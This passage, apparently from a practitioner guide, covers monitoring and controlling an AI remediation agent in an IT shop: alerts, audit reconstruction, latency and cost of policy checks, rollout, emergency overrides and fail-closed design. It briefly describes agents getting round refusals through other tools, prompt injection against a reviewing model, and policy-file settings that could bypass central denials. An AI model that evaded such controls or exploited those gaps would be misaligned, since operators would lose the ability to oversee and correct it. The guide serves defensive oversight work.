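| A refusal, followed by the same effect through another tool | A workaround | Pause the agent |
| Use of a permission after its ticket closed | A copied token, or an outdated status | Revoke the permission |
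| Tickets still closing, but no new audit records | Logging has stopped | Stop the agent until logging works |

The last alert, for missing data, is easy to forget. As OpenTelemetry notes in its November post on the subject, an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The shop can have the harness send a short signal every minute, even when the agent is idle, and set an alert for when the signals stop.

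Anomaly detection looks for departures from the agent's usual behaviour and doesn't need a pattern defined in advance. It tends to work better on the effects of the agent's actions than on the steps it takes. An agent may reach the same diagnosis by a different sequence of steps every night, so an alarm for every new sequence would soon exhaust the engineers. Twelve restarts in a night that normally has two are unusual whatever steps led to them. The shop should also expect false alarms after the vendor changes the model, since the baseline describes the old model's behaviour.

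**Review by a model** can help with the many records that trigger no alert. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, the three models identified the fault that an agent had been working on in 74 to 91 percent of runs when they had the harness's record, and in at most 17 percent when they had only the final code. But they overestimated the share of their citations that were supported by something other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. A model is therefore useful for explaining what probably went wrong, but an ordinary program should compare the logs.

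Prompt injection can mislead the reviewing model too, so that model should be able to raise alerts but not close them or change anything.

Random sampling shows how often alerts miss problems, but it's a poor way to catch rare ones. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 tasks a month and does something harmful in 10 of them. If engineers review a random 5 percent, they have about a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) of missing all 10. The shop should review every irreversible action and use random sampling for the rest.

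Many companies already collect security events from logins, firewalls and servers in one place, known as a SIEM (security information and event management) system. Sending the agent's records there lets an analyst connect them with events the agent had no part in, such as someone using the agent's key on a machine where the agent doesn't run. The SIEM needs the identities, times, decisions and trace numbers, but the full model input can stay in its restricted store.

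An alert is of limited use if the agent can keep acting in the meantime. The IETF draft describes standard messages for notifying other systems that a session or permission is no longer valid. Systems that receive one must enforce the change without undue delay and stop relying on saved copies of earlier decisions. Otherwise, a tool server may keep accepting a stolen key until it expires.

### Reconstructing one incident from the records

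A log is adequate if an outsider can use it to establish what happened. Zhao proposes specifying four things before opening any records: the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, the records needed to settle the matter and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The possible verdicts are that the records support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable.

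In Zhao's example, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditor turns this into a claim about March: before the agent sent any external email with an attachment, a signed-in person had approved a permission that covered the email and named its recipient and attachment. The relevant logs come from three systems: the agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway.

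| Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Only the configuration, which includes an approval step | Undecidable, because a configuration doesn't show what was sent |
| All three logs agree on one email's recipient and attachment, and the server's log shows the approval | That email complied |
| The agent logged a click in its own chat window, but the server's complete log contains no permission | That email broke the rule, so the claim is false |
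| The agent's entry names no permission, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for that email |
| The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the same account | Undecidable for the fourth, because a person may have used the account |

One violation contradicts the claim, but supporting the claim requires evidence about every email in March. The third row also applies to the shop's approvals. A click recorded by the harness is weaker evidence than an approval that a separate server recorded together with the exact firewall change.

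Zhao constructed the case for teaching and hasn't tested the method on real incidents. The shop can turn it into a practical test in an afternoon:

1. A colleague from outside the operations team picks one incident at random. They should pick it from the ticket system, because a list taken from the audit log would leave out any incident the log had missed.
2. Before opening the logs, they write down which rules applied and which records should exist.
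3. They reconstruct the incident from the records alone, without asking the engineers or the agent. For each step, they note which record supports it and which system wrote that record.
4. They rerun each policy decision with the recorded facts and policy version.
5. They compare the agent's log with those of the gateway, the checkout service and the firewall, in both directions.
6. Where they can't decide something, they name the record that would have settled it.

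The colleague should be able to tell what the agent tried, what information it had, who or what authorised each action, and what changed. If they can't tell who approved the firewall rule, the shop knows to add a field for the approver. Before some of these tests, another colleague should delete one refusal from a copy of the agent's log and recompute the chain. If the reconstruction is reported as complete and nobody has noticed the deletion, the shop isn't really comparing its logs.

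## Measuring the cost in latency and money

When the shop's agent asks to restart the checkout service, the policy layer holds the request until it has a decision, and payments keep failing in the meantime. The wait may be a fraction of a millisecond if a rule engine decides, or several minutes if an engineer has to answer a page. An average of the two is of little use, so a company should measure each source of delay separately.

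### Where the delay comes from

Rule evaluation takes almost no time. In Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026), the Agent Governance Toolkit's rule engine took a median of 0.005 ms with one rule and 0.019 ms with 100.

The network trip to the policy engine and back usually takes longer than evaluating the rules. Palumbo and colleagues timed FORGE with 32 agents running at once. The median decision took 0.19 ms at the server but 0.72 ms measured from the agent's side, which includes transport and the surrounding Python code. A longer distance can add much more delay. In *Held While Waiting* (2026), a study of how agent sessions spend their time, a round trip between the test machine and the model it called took about 200 ms. With a policy engine that far away, network delay alone would add about 100 seconds to a task with 500 actions.

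**The time to write a log entry** depends on where the entry is stored. Xi (2026), in *Persona—Execution Separation*, timed the same kinds of check in a test program that kept everything in memory and in a pilot product for financial institutions. Writing an audit entry took about 0.05 ms in the test program and 6 to 9 ms in the product, which used a database.

A checking model takes a second or more if it has to explain its decisions. The one in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) took 1.57 seconds per step on a single graphics processor, while the agent's own model took 3.75 seconds. The checking model wrote 78 tokens on average, enough for a decision, a reason and sometimes a question for the user. Llama Guard 3, which answers only "safe" or "unsafe", took 0.15 seconds on the same hardware, but reviewers have to work out the reason for its decision themselves.

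**Human approval** is the slowest and least predictable check. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex. The median wait for a person's next message was 1.4 minutes, but one wait in ten lasted more than 20 minutes. The developers were mostly giving new instructions, not approving actions, and an engineer who is asleep will probably take longer. The wait also depends on the approval software. Aegis, the policy layer described in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), checks for an answer every two seconds and stops waiting after five minutes. A company should find out what its software does with a request that nobody answers in time.

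### Median and tail latency

Half of all checks finish within the median time. Engineers usually describe the slowest checks, called the tail, with percentiles. Ninety-five percent of checks finish within the 95th percentile (p95), and 99 percent within the 99th (p99).

The median delay per call can badly underestimate the total delay. Zhu and colleagues compared each call's total time with the tool's running time for some 253,000 Codex tool calls. The difference, which covers approvals, starting a shell and passing results back, had a median of 0.13 seconds but a mean of 1.11 seconds, because the slowest 1 percent of calls had delays of at least 10 seconds each. For 500 calls, the estimated total delay is about one minute using the median and more than nine minutes using the mean.

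Long tasks are also likely to include a slow check. If slow checks occur independently, a task with 500 checks has a 99 percent chance of including at least one slower than the p99 latency.

### What the published figures include

Most published measurements come from the product's developers, and each covers a different part of the request path. In *AgentWall*, Aravind (2026) tested a policy layer for agents that run on a developer's own machine. AgentGuard's *Latency and deployment modes* describes a local machine-learning filter for messages and tool calls.

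| System | Reported delay | What the figure includes | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's toolkit | 0.069 ms median, 0.416 ms p99 | Rules, a trust score, a privilege check and an audit entry | One process on a Windows computer, no disk or network |
| AgentWall | 0.198 ms mean | The policy decision | 14 tests on a Mac |
| FORGE, server side | 0.19 ms median | Rules, queueing and updates to the event graph | 32 agents at once |
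| FORGE, client side | 0.72 ms median | The same, plus transport and code on the agent's side | 32 agents at once |
| Aegis | 8.3 ms median, 23.1 ms p99 | Reading the arguments, a web request to the gateway, pattern matching and rules | 1,000 calls on a local deployment |
| AgentGuard's filter | About 1 s in one place and 2–3 s in another, both p95 | Scoring one message | An ordinary processor; the design goal was 15 ms |

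The figures in this table were measured under different conditions, so they don't rank the systems. Microsoft's figure is about 120 times smaller than Aegis's, but 68 percent of it is the time taken to write an audit entry in memory. If Microsoft's toolkit had to wait for a database write as slow as the one Xi measured, its total would be over 6 ms, and most of the gap would disappear. FORGE was serving 32 agents, while Aegis handled calls one at a time. The rules and the reported statistics also differ. AgentWall's p95 of 0.745 ms is its slowest result, because 14 tests are too few for a meaningful p95. That result came from the first test, so it may include start-up time.

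Fast checks can still make wrong decisions. AgentWall made the expected decision in 13 of its 14 tests, and in the other it blocked a deletion that it should have referred to a person. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its developers' test set, but they based these on known techniques, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. It also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 percent. All six were database queries containing an "or" condition, which matched one of its attack patterns. A company whose agents query databases all day might see a much higher rate.

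All the rule-based checks still take little time compared with the agent's task. In the pilot product that Xi measured, which had the slower checks, they took a total of 41 to 69 ms per task, or about 0.1 percent of the run time without approvals.

### A task with 500 actions

The effect on a long task is easier to judge in seconds. The table assumes that:

- the agent does nothing else while it waits
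- every check takes the stated time, so medians stand in for means
- the policy layer blocks nothing

The one-second model and the five-minute approvals are round numbers chosen for the example.

| Control | Calculation | Added time |
|---|---|---:|
| Rules inside one process, as in Microsoft's test | 500 × 0.069 ms | 0.03 s |
| Rules behind a local gateway, as with Aegis | 500 × 8.3 ms | 4 s |
| A checking model for every action | 500 × 1 s | 500 s |
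| A checking model for a tenth of the actions | 50 × 1 s | 50 s |
| Five human approvals | 5 × 5 min | 25 min |

At the average speeds in the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, 500 tool calls would take about 3.3 hours. A local gateway would add 0.03 percent to that time, a model that checks everything about 4 percent, and the five approvals about 13 percent. A company that wants faster agents should therefore reduce the number of approvals and model checks first, since replacing an 8 ms rule engine with a 1 ms one would save less than four seconds over the 500 calls.

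One second may be too low an estimate for a checking model. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested a checker that reads the whole conversation before an agent changes a customer's record. Its median delay was 7.9 seconds with GPT-5.4, 11.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 19.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini to check a GPT-5.4 agent cut the delay to 2.6 seconds. The checker ran only once or twice per task because it skipped calls that only read data. Even so, it raised the average task time with GPT-5.4 from 32.4 to 45.3 seconds.

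Some of this work can happen in advance. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that enforces the written instructions of an agent's add-on skills, takes 4.38 seconds per run. One model call, which translates the instructions into formal rules, accounts for 92.5 percent of that time. If a company saves the translation and reuses it, each run involves little more than the check itself, which takes 0.27 seconds.

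AgentGuard can also deliver a message first and score it afterwards. This removes the wait, but it suits only messages that someone can still recall and actions that are easy to undo.

### The cost of a denial

After a denied call, the agent must query its model again for an alternative, which usually takes far longer than the check. The model took 11.5 seconds per step on average in the sessions Zhu and colleagues recorded. At that rate, if Aegis wrongly blocked 1.2 percent of calls in the 500-action task, the six extra steps would take over a minute, compared with four seconds for all the checks together.

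FORGE shows the same effect. On the customer-service tasks in tau2-Bench, averaged over three models, airline runs took 70.7 seconds with FORGE and 67.1 without it, while retail runs took about the same time with or without it. Palumbo and colleagues report that mean run time changed by less than 7 percent and the API cost of model calls by less than 4 percent. For Gemini alone, airline runs took 8 percent longer. A hundred FORGE decisions take less than a tenth of a second, so most of the extra time must come from additional model calls or from chance.

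Runs slowed down more where denials were more common. In a system of five agents that research drug side effects, a supervising agent had to approve each new session before it could read official drug labels. FORGE blocked 40 calls in 15 runs, the agents asked for approval and tried again, and the average run took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4 and cost about a fifth more. On the prompt injection benchmark AgentDojo, FORGE's more detailed policy raised the median run time by about 6 percent but the mean by 30 percent, from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds. Most runs probably changed little while a minority became much slower.

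A cheap check that blocks too much can cost more than an expensive one. Kang and colleagues compared their checking model with ToolGuard, a set of fixed Python checks that incur no model fees. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, 200 airline runs cost $47.07 without any control, $50.26 with the checking model and $58.76 with ToolGuard. Only 59 of the 261 changes the agent attempted under ToolGuard went through, and further attempts accounted for the difference in cost. The agent also completed fewer tasks with ToolGuard.

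### The cost of a task in money

A policy layer adds four main costs to a task:

```
added cost = (model checks × cost per check)
           + (retries × cost per agent step)
           + (gigabytes stored × storage price)
           + (staff hours × hourly cost)
```

The cost of a check is the number of tokens the checking model reads times the price per token read, plus the number it writes times the price per token written. Zhu and colleagues list mid-2026 prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written for Claude Haiku 4.5, and three times as much for Sonnet 4.6. An agent step in their sessions cost 11 cents on average. At 1.2 tool calls per step, 500 tool calls would cost about $46 before any controls.

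Suppose a tenth of the actions go to Haiku, which reads 20,000 tokens and writes 100 each time. Six harmless calls are blocked, and each block adds one step. An engineer spends two minutes on each of five approvals and ten minutes on one false alarm.

| Added cost | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Checking model | 50 checks | 2.05 cents each, from the listed token prices | $1.03 |
| Retries | 6 steps | 11 cents each, the recorded average | $0.66 |
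| Trace storage | 0.26 GB | $1 per GB for the whole retention period (assumed) | $0.26 |
| Staff time | 20 minutes | $60 an hour (assumed) | $20.00 |
| **Total** | | | **$21.95** |

Staff time makes up about 90 percent of the total, and its share would stay above 80 percent even if the hourly cost were halved or the checking model's price doubled. The table counts the engineer's working time but not the time the agent spends waiting. The agent may wait 25 minutes for five approvals while the engineer spends ten minutes reading the requests.

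For the shop's remediation agent, the company should add a fifth term, the sales it loses while the agent waits. An incident that takes a dozen tool calls costs about a dollar in model fees. If customers can't pay during a five-minute wait for approval, the lost orders will probably cost far more, which is a good reason to use a fixed rule to decide on restarts.

Prompt caching makes checking models much cheaper to run. Vendors store a recent prompt and charge about a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. If 19,000 of the 20,000 tokens come from the cache, Haiku could check all 500 actions for about $1.80, provided the checks run close enough together that the cache doesn't expire. Claude Code's two-stage checker also saves money this way, because its second stage processes almost the same text as the first. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging users on several plans for the checker's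 tokens, so some companies won't see this cost on their bills.

**Trace storage** grows quickly if the harness saves the model's whole input at every step, because each input repeats most of the one before. An average step in the recorded sessions had about 154,000 input tokens, of which fewer than 7,000 were new or had dropped out of the cache. At four bytes per token, the 500-action task produces 0.26 GB of full inputs but only about 12 MB of new text. The company can save only the new text if it also records each time the harness shortens the history, so that an investigator can rebuild the exact input.

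Sampling reduces the volume further. The harness should select which traces to keep after a task ends, when any denials by the policy layer have been recorded. It can then keep every trace with a denial, an error or an irreversible action, and a small random share of the others. The audit log does not need sampling, because at roughly a kilobyte per record, 500 actions take up half a megabyte.

**False alarms** are much more expensive when people have to deal with them than when the agent does. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include at least one denial by the checking model. If an engineer spent five minutes on each affected session, the 100 or so in every 1,000 sessions would take up a full working day.

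### Measuring the overhead on a company's own workload

Evaluators need to replay recorded calls to measure precisely how much delay the checks add, and to run the agent with its model to see what happens after a call is denied. Model calls vary so much in duration that a delay of a few milliseconds can't be detected in a full run. Xi tried to measure the delay by comparing runs with and without the checks, but had to add up the times of the individual checks instead.

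1. **Choose about 30 tasks from past incidents.** Some should include an action that the policy forbids. The company should run them in staging, with the same gateway, log database and network distances as in production.

2. **Replay the recorded tool calls without a model,** first with the policy layer off and then with it on. Since the calls are identical, any consistent difference comes from the policy layer. *ActPlane* replayed 68 tool actions in this way and found an overhead of 1.9 percent with 32 rules. The first few calls should be discarded because they include start-up time. The company should also repeat the test with as many agents as it expects on its busiest night.

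3. **Record the time at each boundary:** when the harness sends the call, when the engine receives it, when the engine decides, when the log write finishes and when the tool starts. The gaps between these times show which part to improve. The machines' clocks must agree to within a millisecond or so, or the network figures will be meaningless.

4. **Run the full tasks with the model,** several times with the policy layer off and several times with it on. Alternating between the two prevents a slow evening at the model vendor from affecting only one side. Shadow mode isn't enough here, because it causes no retries.

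5. **Follow each denial to its end.** The company should count the model calls, tokens and seconds until the agent either succeeds some other way or gives up. It is easy to miss these costs. The delays per check that Kang and colleagues report leave out blocked calls, because no tool result followed them, and only the times for whole tasks include the retries.

6. **Time the human approvals separately.** Useful points are when the request went out, when the engineer opened it, when they answered and when the agent resumed. The results should be split by time of day, since an average over day and night describes neither.

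7. **Report the mean, median, p95 and p99, and the cost per successful task.** A policy that makes agents give up early will look cheap if the company counts only the cost per attempt. The opposite can happen too. In the airline tests by Palumbo and colleagues, FORGE raised the average cost of an attempt from 25.7 to 26.6 cents, including the model that played the customer. It also raised the success rate from 74.7 to 81.5 percent, so the cost per successful task fell from 34.4 to 32.6 cents.

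## Integrating the controls and running them day to day

The shop could install its gateway, load all its rules and turn on enforcement in one evening. But if a rule contained a misspelt service name, the agent could not restart that service in the next outage. A gradual rollout lets the shop find such mistakes while they are still harmless, but leaves the agent less restricted in the meantime.

### The order of a rollout

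The numbers in this table are starting points for a company of the shop's size, not an established standard.

| Step | What the shop does | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Lists every agent with its owner, tools and credentials | For 30 days, every agent in the login and gateway logs matches an entry with a named owner |
| 2. One harness | Connects only the remediation agent | Test restarts appear in both the gateway's log and the service's own log; forbidden ones fail through every channel |
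| 3. Shadow mode | Evaluates real calls without blocking any | At least 30 days and 300 calls, including some from every tool |
| 4. Review | Examines each call that the rules would have blocked | Every would-be block has an explanation, and the corrected rules would block none of the next 300 harmless calls |
| 5. First enforcement | Enforces the rules on irreversible actions | For 30 days, every test violation fails and engineers answer approval requests within the agreed time |
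| 6. Widening | Enforces the rules on restarts, then on reading, then connects the next agent | Wrong blocks stay below 1 percent, and an engineer can override one within five minutes in a drill |

The figure is 300 because, if the rules wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless calls, they would let 300 harmless calls in a row through only about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300), assuming the calls are independent.

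A register of agents is not enough for the first step, because it contains only the agents somebody registered. Microsoft (2026) says that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in its Agent 365 product since May, but this vendor figure doesn't show how many they missed. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, an agent deployed without an agent identity and a gateway setting is also missing from the console list where administrators choose which agents a policy covers. The shop should therefore compare its register with login records, issued keys and the model vendors' bills. NHIMG, a group that publishes on the identities of software and AI agents, also recommends comparing the models, tools and data sources used in a session with those in the inventory.

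AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two shadow-mode settings, one for a whole policy engine and one for a single rule. AWS counts how often each log-only rule would have changed a decision. According to AWS, enforcing a rule whose count stays at zero won't block current traffic.

A zero can be misleading in a first rollout, because AWS tests each log-only rule against the rules in force but not against other log-only rules. If the shop adds a `permit` for restarts and a `forbid` for holiday weekends, both in log-only mode, the `forbid` never changes a decision, because the engine already denies every restart when no `permit` is in force. The shop should first make all its rules active and put the whole engine in log-only mode. The engine then evaluates the rules together, and the gateway ignores the result. For later additions, the shop can use the single-rule log-only setting.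 New rules are active by default, so a rule added without that setting takes effect untested.

Google Cloud's *IAM policies overview* recommends a similar dry run in staging. That should catch misspelt names, but staging has no real outages, so the shop also needs several weeks of production traffic.

Suppose the agent handles 40 incidents in six weeks and makes 480 calls, of which the rules would have blocked 19. The review might find the following:

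| Would-be blocks | Cause | Response |
|---:|---|---|
| 11 | The gateway had an old copy of the ticket's status | Look up the status at each call |
| 5 | A third restart within an hour | Ask operations whether two is too few |
| 2 | A restart of a service that isn't on the list | Keep the rule and find out why the agent tried |
| 1 | A tool had a new name | Update the rule and add an alert for such changes |

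The shop can replay all 480 calls through the corrected rules in minutes. But it corrected the rules using these same calls, so it needs later calls to measure the error rate fairly.

Enforcement should begin with irreversible actions because they are rare and wrongly blocking one usually only causes a delay. Wrongly blocking a restart prolongs an outage, so enforcement on restarts can wait until the rules have proved reliable. Until step 5, the agent shouldn't hold any credential for an irreversible action, since shadow mode would record the damage but not prevent it. The shop will therefore have few real examples of such actions and will have to rely mostly on test cases.

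### Why integration is expensive

Each framework for building agents has its own place to attach a check. Microsoft says that customers have to rewrite the same policy for every framework they use, and had been patching the gaps with custom checks throughout their code. Microsoft wrote this to introduce its own remedy, the Agent Control Specification, but a company that uses two frameworks can easily confirm the problem.

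The specification puts the rules and the places where they apply into one file, which works in several programming languages. It defines eight points for checks, from the agent's startup through its model and tool calls to its shutdown. The company writes its rules once, but it still has to build and test a connection for every harness so that the harness calls the policy engine at those points and supplies a snapshot of the session. If one harness leaves earlier tool calls out of its snapshot, the shop's rule about emailing after reading payment records won't work there.

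**Agents inside purchased software.** When a help-desk product includes an agent, the customer usually has to rely on narrow credentials and a gateway in front of its own systems. The vendor may update the agent without clear release notes. NHIMG recommends reauthorising an agent before a new version runs, with explicit approval for any release that adds access to files, commands or stored secrets. A customer can't do this if the vendor updates the product automatically, but it can use the contract to require notice of changes to the agent.

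**Duplicate policy engines.** Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs* (2026) describes guardrails in its Foundry platform that can check user input, tool calls, tool responses and final output. A company that also has a gateway and harness permissions has three layers that can block the same tool call. If the shop raises its restart limit from two to three at the gateway but not in the harness, the harness blocks the third restart, and the gateway's log has no record of it because the call never arrived. Each rule should be set in only one layer where possible, and each refusal should identify the layer that produced it. Buying everything from one vendor doesn't avoid the problem. Microsoft (2026) notes that the services it offers alongside Foundry aren't interchangeable.

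**Identity systems are made for people.** Companies usually close an employee's account when HR records a departure, but nothing similar happens when a team stops using an agent or the engineer responsible for it leaves. An agent also can't confirm a login on a phone. Foundry can give an agent its own identity and let it act with its own permissions or those of a signed-in user. No user is signed in when the remediation agent works at night, so it needs its own permissions. The shop should add an expiry date and a second owner to each agent's entry.

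**Tool definitions that change.** A supplier might rename `restart_service` to `service_restart`. A policy engine that denies by default will then stop the agent from restarting the service. One that allows by default will let the agent restart services without limit, because the rule restricting restarts still refers to the old name. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification, recommends comparing a hash of each tool's content with a registered one. In strict mode, the policy layer blocks tools that have no registered hash. The supplier of a remote tool can still change what the tool does without changing its name or description, so the IT shop also has to repeat its tests.

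### Microsoft's toolkit and Amazon's managed service

The two products in the table divide the work differently. Rego is the rule language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine, and YAML is a common format for configuration files.

| | Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit | Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Open-source software that the customer runs, in public preview | Managed service, generally available since March 2026 |
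| What it intercepts | Tool calls, access to resources and messages between agents, wherever the customer connects it | Tool calls that pass through an AgentCore gateway |
| Rule languages | YAML, Rego and Cedar | Cedar, with Dogwood for sequences |
| If no rule applies | Allows the action, unless the customer chooses strict mode | Denies the action |
| Left to the customer | Connecting each harness, managing credentials, checking that actions worked | Routing calls through the gateway, supplying facts beyond the tool's arguments, setting up permissions |

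Because the defaults are opposite, setup mistakes have opposite effects. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes a developer who installs the toolkit but forgets to load any rules. The dashboard shows the agent as "governed" while every action goes through. With AgentCore, a missing rule blocks the agent, which is annoying, but somebody will notice. AWS also warns that when rules about earlier events are active, tool calls fail unless the gateway's role has one extra permission.

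Microsoft acknowledges several limitations in its toolkit. The toolkit doesn't revoke credentials between tasks, so an agent that received an email token for one task still has it during the next. Its log records that the policy layer allowed a restart, but not whether the service came back. It also doesn't connect separate tool calls that together leak data, although rules under the newer Agent Control Specification can use earlier calls if the harness supplies them.

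The May draft's default settings also need attention. They limit an agent to ten tool calls per request. If the harness treats a whole incident as one request, the agent will stop after the tenth call even if the incident needs a dozen.

There is little independent evidence of how the toolkit performs in production. The consultancy Rubinlake's assessment, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, found no documented production deployments. It reports that version 4 merged 45 Python packages into five, which meant migration work for early users, and that outside testers had published 15 ways around the controls. Rubinlake recommends a short trial on one non-critical agent, with the exact version fixed. Microsoft has since published endorsements of the Agent Control Specification from IBM, KPMG and others, but the endorsements contain no measurements. Microsoft also tells customers that they are responsible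 for validating the whole implementation.

### Who may change a rule

Microsoft promotes Foundry as a way for a central team to set the boundaries and other teams to work freely within them. Central rules are more consistent, and an auditor has only one set to read. However, the central team may be asleep when a rule stops operations staff from ending an outage. Rubinlake points out that changing a policy in Microsoft's toolkit means editing a file, running tests and deploying the result. Security and legal staff therefore depend on engineers for every change, and an on-call engineer may have to do all three steps while customers can't pay.

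The shop could divide its rules by how much harm a hasty change could do:

| Rule | Owner | During an outage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't change the audit log or its own permissions | Security team | Nobody can suspend the rule |
| Restart limits | Operations team, within a range that security has approved | The on-call engineer can raise the limit from two an hour to five until the ticket closes |
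| Approval of firewall changes | Network team | A second on-call engineer can approve a temporary block |

No agent should be able to edit these rules, including coding agents, which may have write access to the place where the company stores its policy files.

The policy software has to enforce this division. Under Microsoft's May draft, a team can't replace a company-wide denial with a permission of the same name. But a team's file can set `inherit: false`, which excludes every policy above it, including the company's denials. A team could also add a permission under a new name with a higher priority. The engine applies the first matching rule in order of priority, so it would apparently allow the action, although the draft states elsewhere that a denial from any source blocks it. A company that relies on central denials should test both workarounds in a team policy.

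Before a rule change takes effect, the IT team can run last month's calls through the old and new versions and have a second person review every decision that differs. It can then apply the new version to one gateway before the others.

AgentCore also lets an administrator undo a faulty `forbid` within seconds by moving the rule back to log-only mode. Moving a `permit` to log-only mode blocks everything that only that rule allowed, so an engineer who tries to relax the rules in a hurry may tighten them. Restoring the whole previous version of the rules is safer, provided the tools still have the names those rules use. During an incident, the shop should avoid changing rules that refer to earlier events, because AgentCore ends the agent's session when such a rule changes.

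### Overriding a rule in an emergency

Suppose the checkout service has failed twice in an hour and the policy layer blocks the agent from restarting it a third time, but an engineer who has read the logs wants to go ahead. It is usually safest for the engineer to restart the service personally, using an emergency account, and leave the agent's rules unchanged. That way, nobody has to remember to revoke a new permission from the agent later.

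If the agent has to do the work, the override should cover one action on one service and expire automatically. In Cedar, the engineer can't override a `forbid` by adding a temporary permission, so the rule's author has to write the exception into the `forbid` beforehand.

The record of an override should include the engineer's name, the reason and the expiry time, as well as the usual audit fields. The system should also notify a second person immediately. Requiring that person's approval would be safer, but a small company may have only one engineer awake. On the next working day, the rule's owner should decide whether the rule was wrong or the circumstances were unusual.

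### Stopping an agent halfway through a change

Microsoft advertises a "kill switch" that immediately terminates an agent, but this doesn't repair what the agent has left half finished. Suppose the shop runs its checkout service on two servers, and the agent takes one out of use to restart it safely. If an engineer stops the agent at that moment, the shop is left with half its usual capacity, and nothing will restore the other half.

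A long-established remedy is to give each step an undo action before the work begins. Microsoft's *Tutorial 11 — Saga Orchestration* explains that if a step fails, its toolkit undoes the completed steps in reverse order. If the toolkit can't undo one of them, it marks the whole task as needing a person.

| Step | Undo action |
|---|---|
| 1. Take server A out of use | Put server A back |
| 2. Restart the service on server A | None needed, but check that it responds |
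| 3. Put server A back | Take it out again |

The toolkit treats a step without an undo action as a failed undo, so every stop after the restart would wake an engineer. The shop can avoid this by using the health check as the undo action for step 2.

The other problem is timeouts. The toolkit marks a step as failed if it takes too long, and it undoes only completed steps. If server A left service just after the time limit, the toolkit wouldn't put it back. The undo program should check the actual state of each server rather than rely only on the list of completed steps.

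Ordinary code, rather than the agent, should run the undo actions, using its own credential. The agent may be the reason for the stop, and if the undo actions relied on its credential, revoking that credential would disable them too. Engineers also need two ways to stop an agent. If they only doubt the diagnosis, they can let the current step finish and stop the next one. If the agent seems to be following an attacker's instructions, they should revoke its access at once and deal with the half-finished work afterwards.

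### When the policy engine is down

If the checkout service runs out of memory at 02:00 while the policy engine isn't responding, a system that fails closed blocks the agent and leaves the restart to an engineer. A system that fails open lets the agent restart the service, but also lets it do anything else its credentials permit.

Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), a record of a design decision, explains why the toolkit's policy engine denies every action it can't evaluate and has no setting to change this. If the engine allowed those actions, an attacker who could provoke errors could bypass every rule. Microsoft accepts that a mistake in a policy will block legitimate actions until somebody fixes it, but argues that people notice blocked actions quickly, while a failure that lets actions through may go unnoticed.

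Microsoft's May draft is less consistent. One section requires a denial if the toolkit can't communicate with an external policy engine. Another applies the default action, which is to allow, if every external engine returns an error. A company that uses Cedar or Rego this way should disconnect the engine in staging and send a forbidden call to see whether it is blocked.

These decisions also cover only errors the policy software can handle. If the engine is unreachable, the gateway or harness has to decide.

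The shop can estimate how much delay failing closed would cause. At the rate in the earlier example, it has about 350 incidents a year. Suppose each incident needs a restart, the engine is unavailable 0.1 percent of the time, and an engineer takes 20 minutes to respond.

| Assumption | Incidents a year without the engine | Extra outage a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| The engine and the checkout service fail independently | 0.35 | 7 minutes |
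| One incident in 50 also takes down the engine | 7 | 140 minutes |

The second case is quite plausible if the engine and the checkout service share a network, a database or a cloud region, so moving the engine elsewhere may save more sales than failing open would.

The gateway also doesn't have to treat every action the same way. It can hold a few fixed fallback rules that need no policy engine:

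| Action | While the engine is down |
|---|---|
| Search the checkout service's log | Allow, and record the search locally |
| Restart `checkout-api` | Allow once, then page an engineer |
| Read payment records | Deny |
| Add a firewall proposal to the queue | Deny; the agent describes the change in the ticket |
| Any irreversible action | Deny |

An attacker who crashed the engine would gain one restart, causing a brief interruption. One restart is often enough, so the shop would lose little in most incidents. If the gateway can't write its local record either, it should deny everything. An engineer needs a way to restart the service without the gateway, and the shop should regularly test both arrangements by switching off the engine in staging.

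Approvals need a fallback too. Under Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, an action that needs approval must not go ahead if no approval system is available. The agent should then leave its proposal in the ticket and page someone, because otherwise staff could not tell whether actions were blocked overnight or none were needed.

### Signs that the controls are failing

Controls often get weaker through small changes that each seem reasonable. A monthly review of a few numbers can reveal this:

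| Sign | What to measure | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rising overrides | Overrides per 100 denials, for each rule | Correct the rule if one rule accounts for most of them; otherwise review how engineers use overrides |
| Unused alerts | Share of alerts that led somebody to investigate or change something | Remove or rewrite an alert that nobody has acted on in three months |
| Agents outside the inventory | Agent identities in the logs without an entry or a current owner | Suspend their credentials until somebody takes responsibility |
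| Broad exceptions | Rules that cover all tools or services, or that have no expiry date | Replace each with the specific actions people have used it for |
| Rules stuck in shadow mode | Number of days since each rule entered log-only mode | Enforce the rule or delete it |
| No denials at all | Result of a forbidden test call each day | Treat a test call that succeeds as an incident |

A rise in overrides is the hardest of these to interpret. Suppose engineers overrode 2 of 40 denials in September and 15 of 45 in November. If 12 of the 15 concerned the restart limit, that limit is probably too low. If the 15 were spread over ten rules, engineers may have got into the habit of overriding whatever blocks them, in which case changing the rules won't help much.

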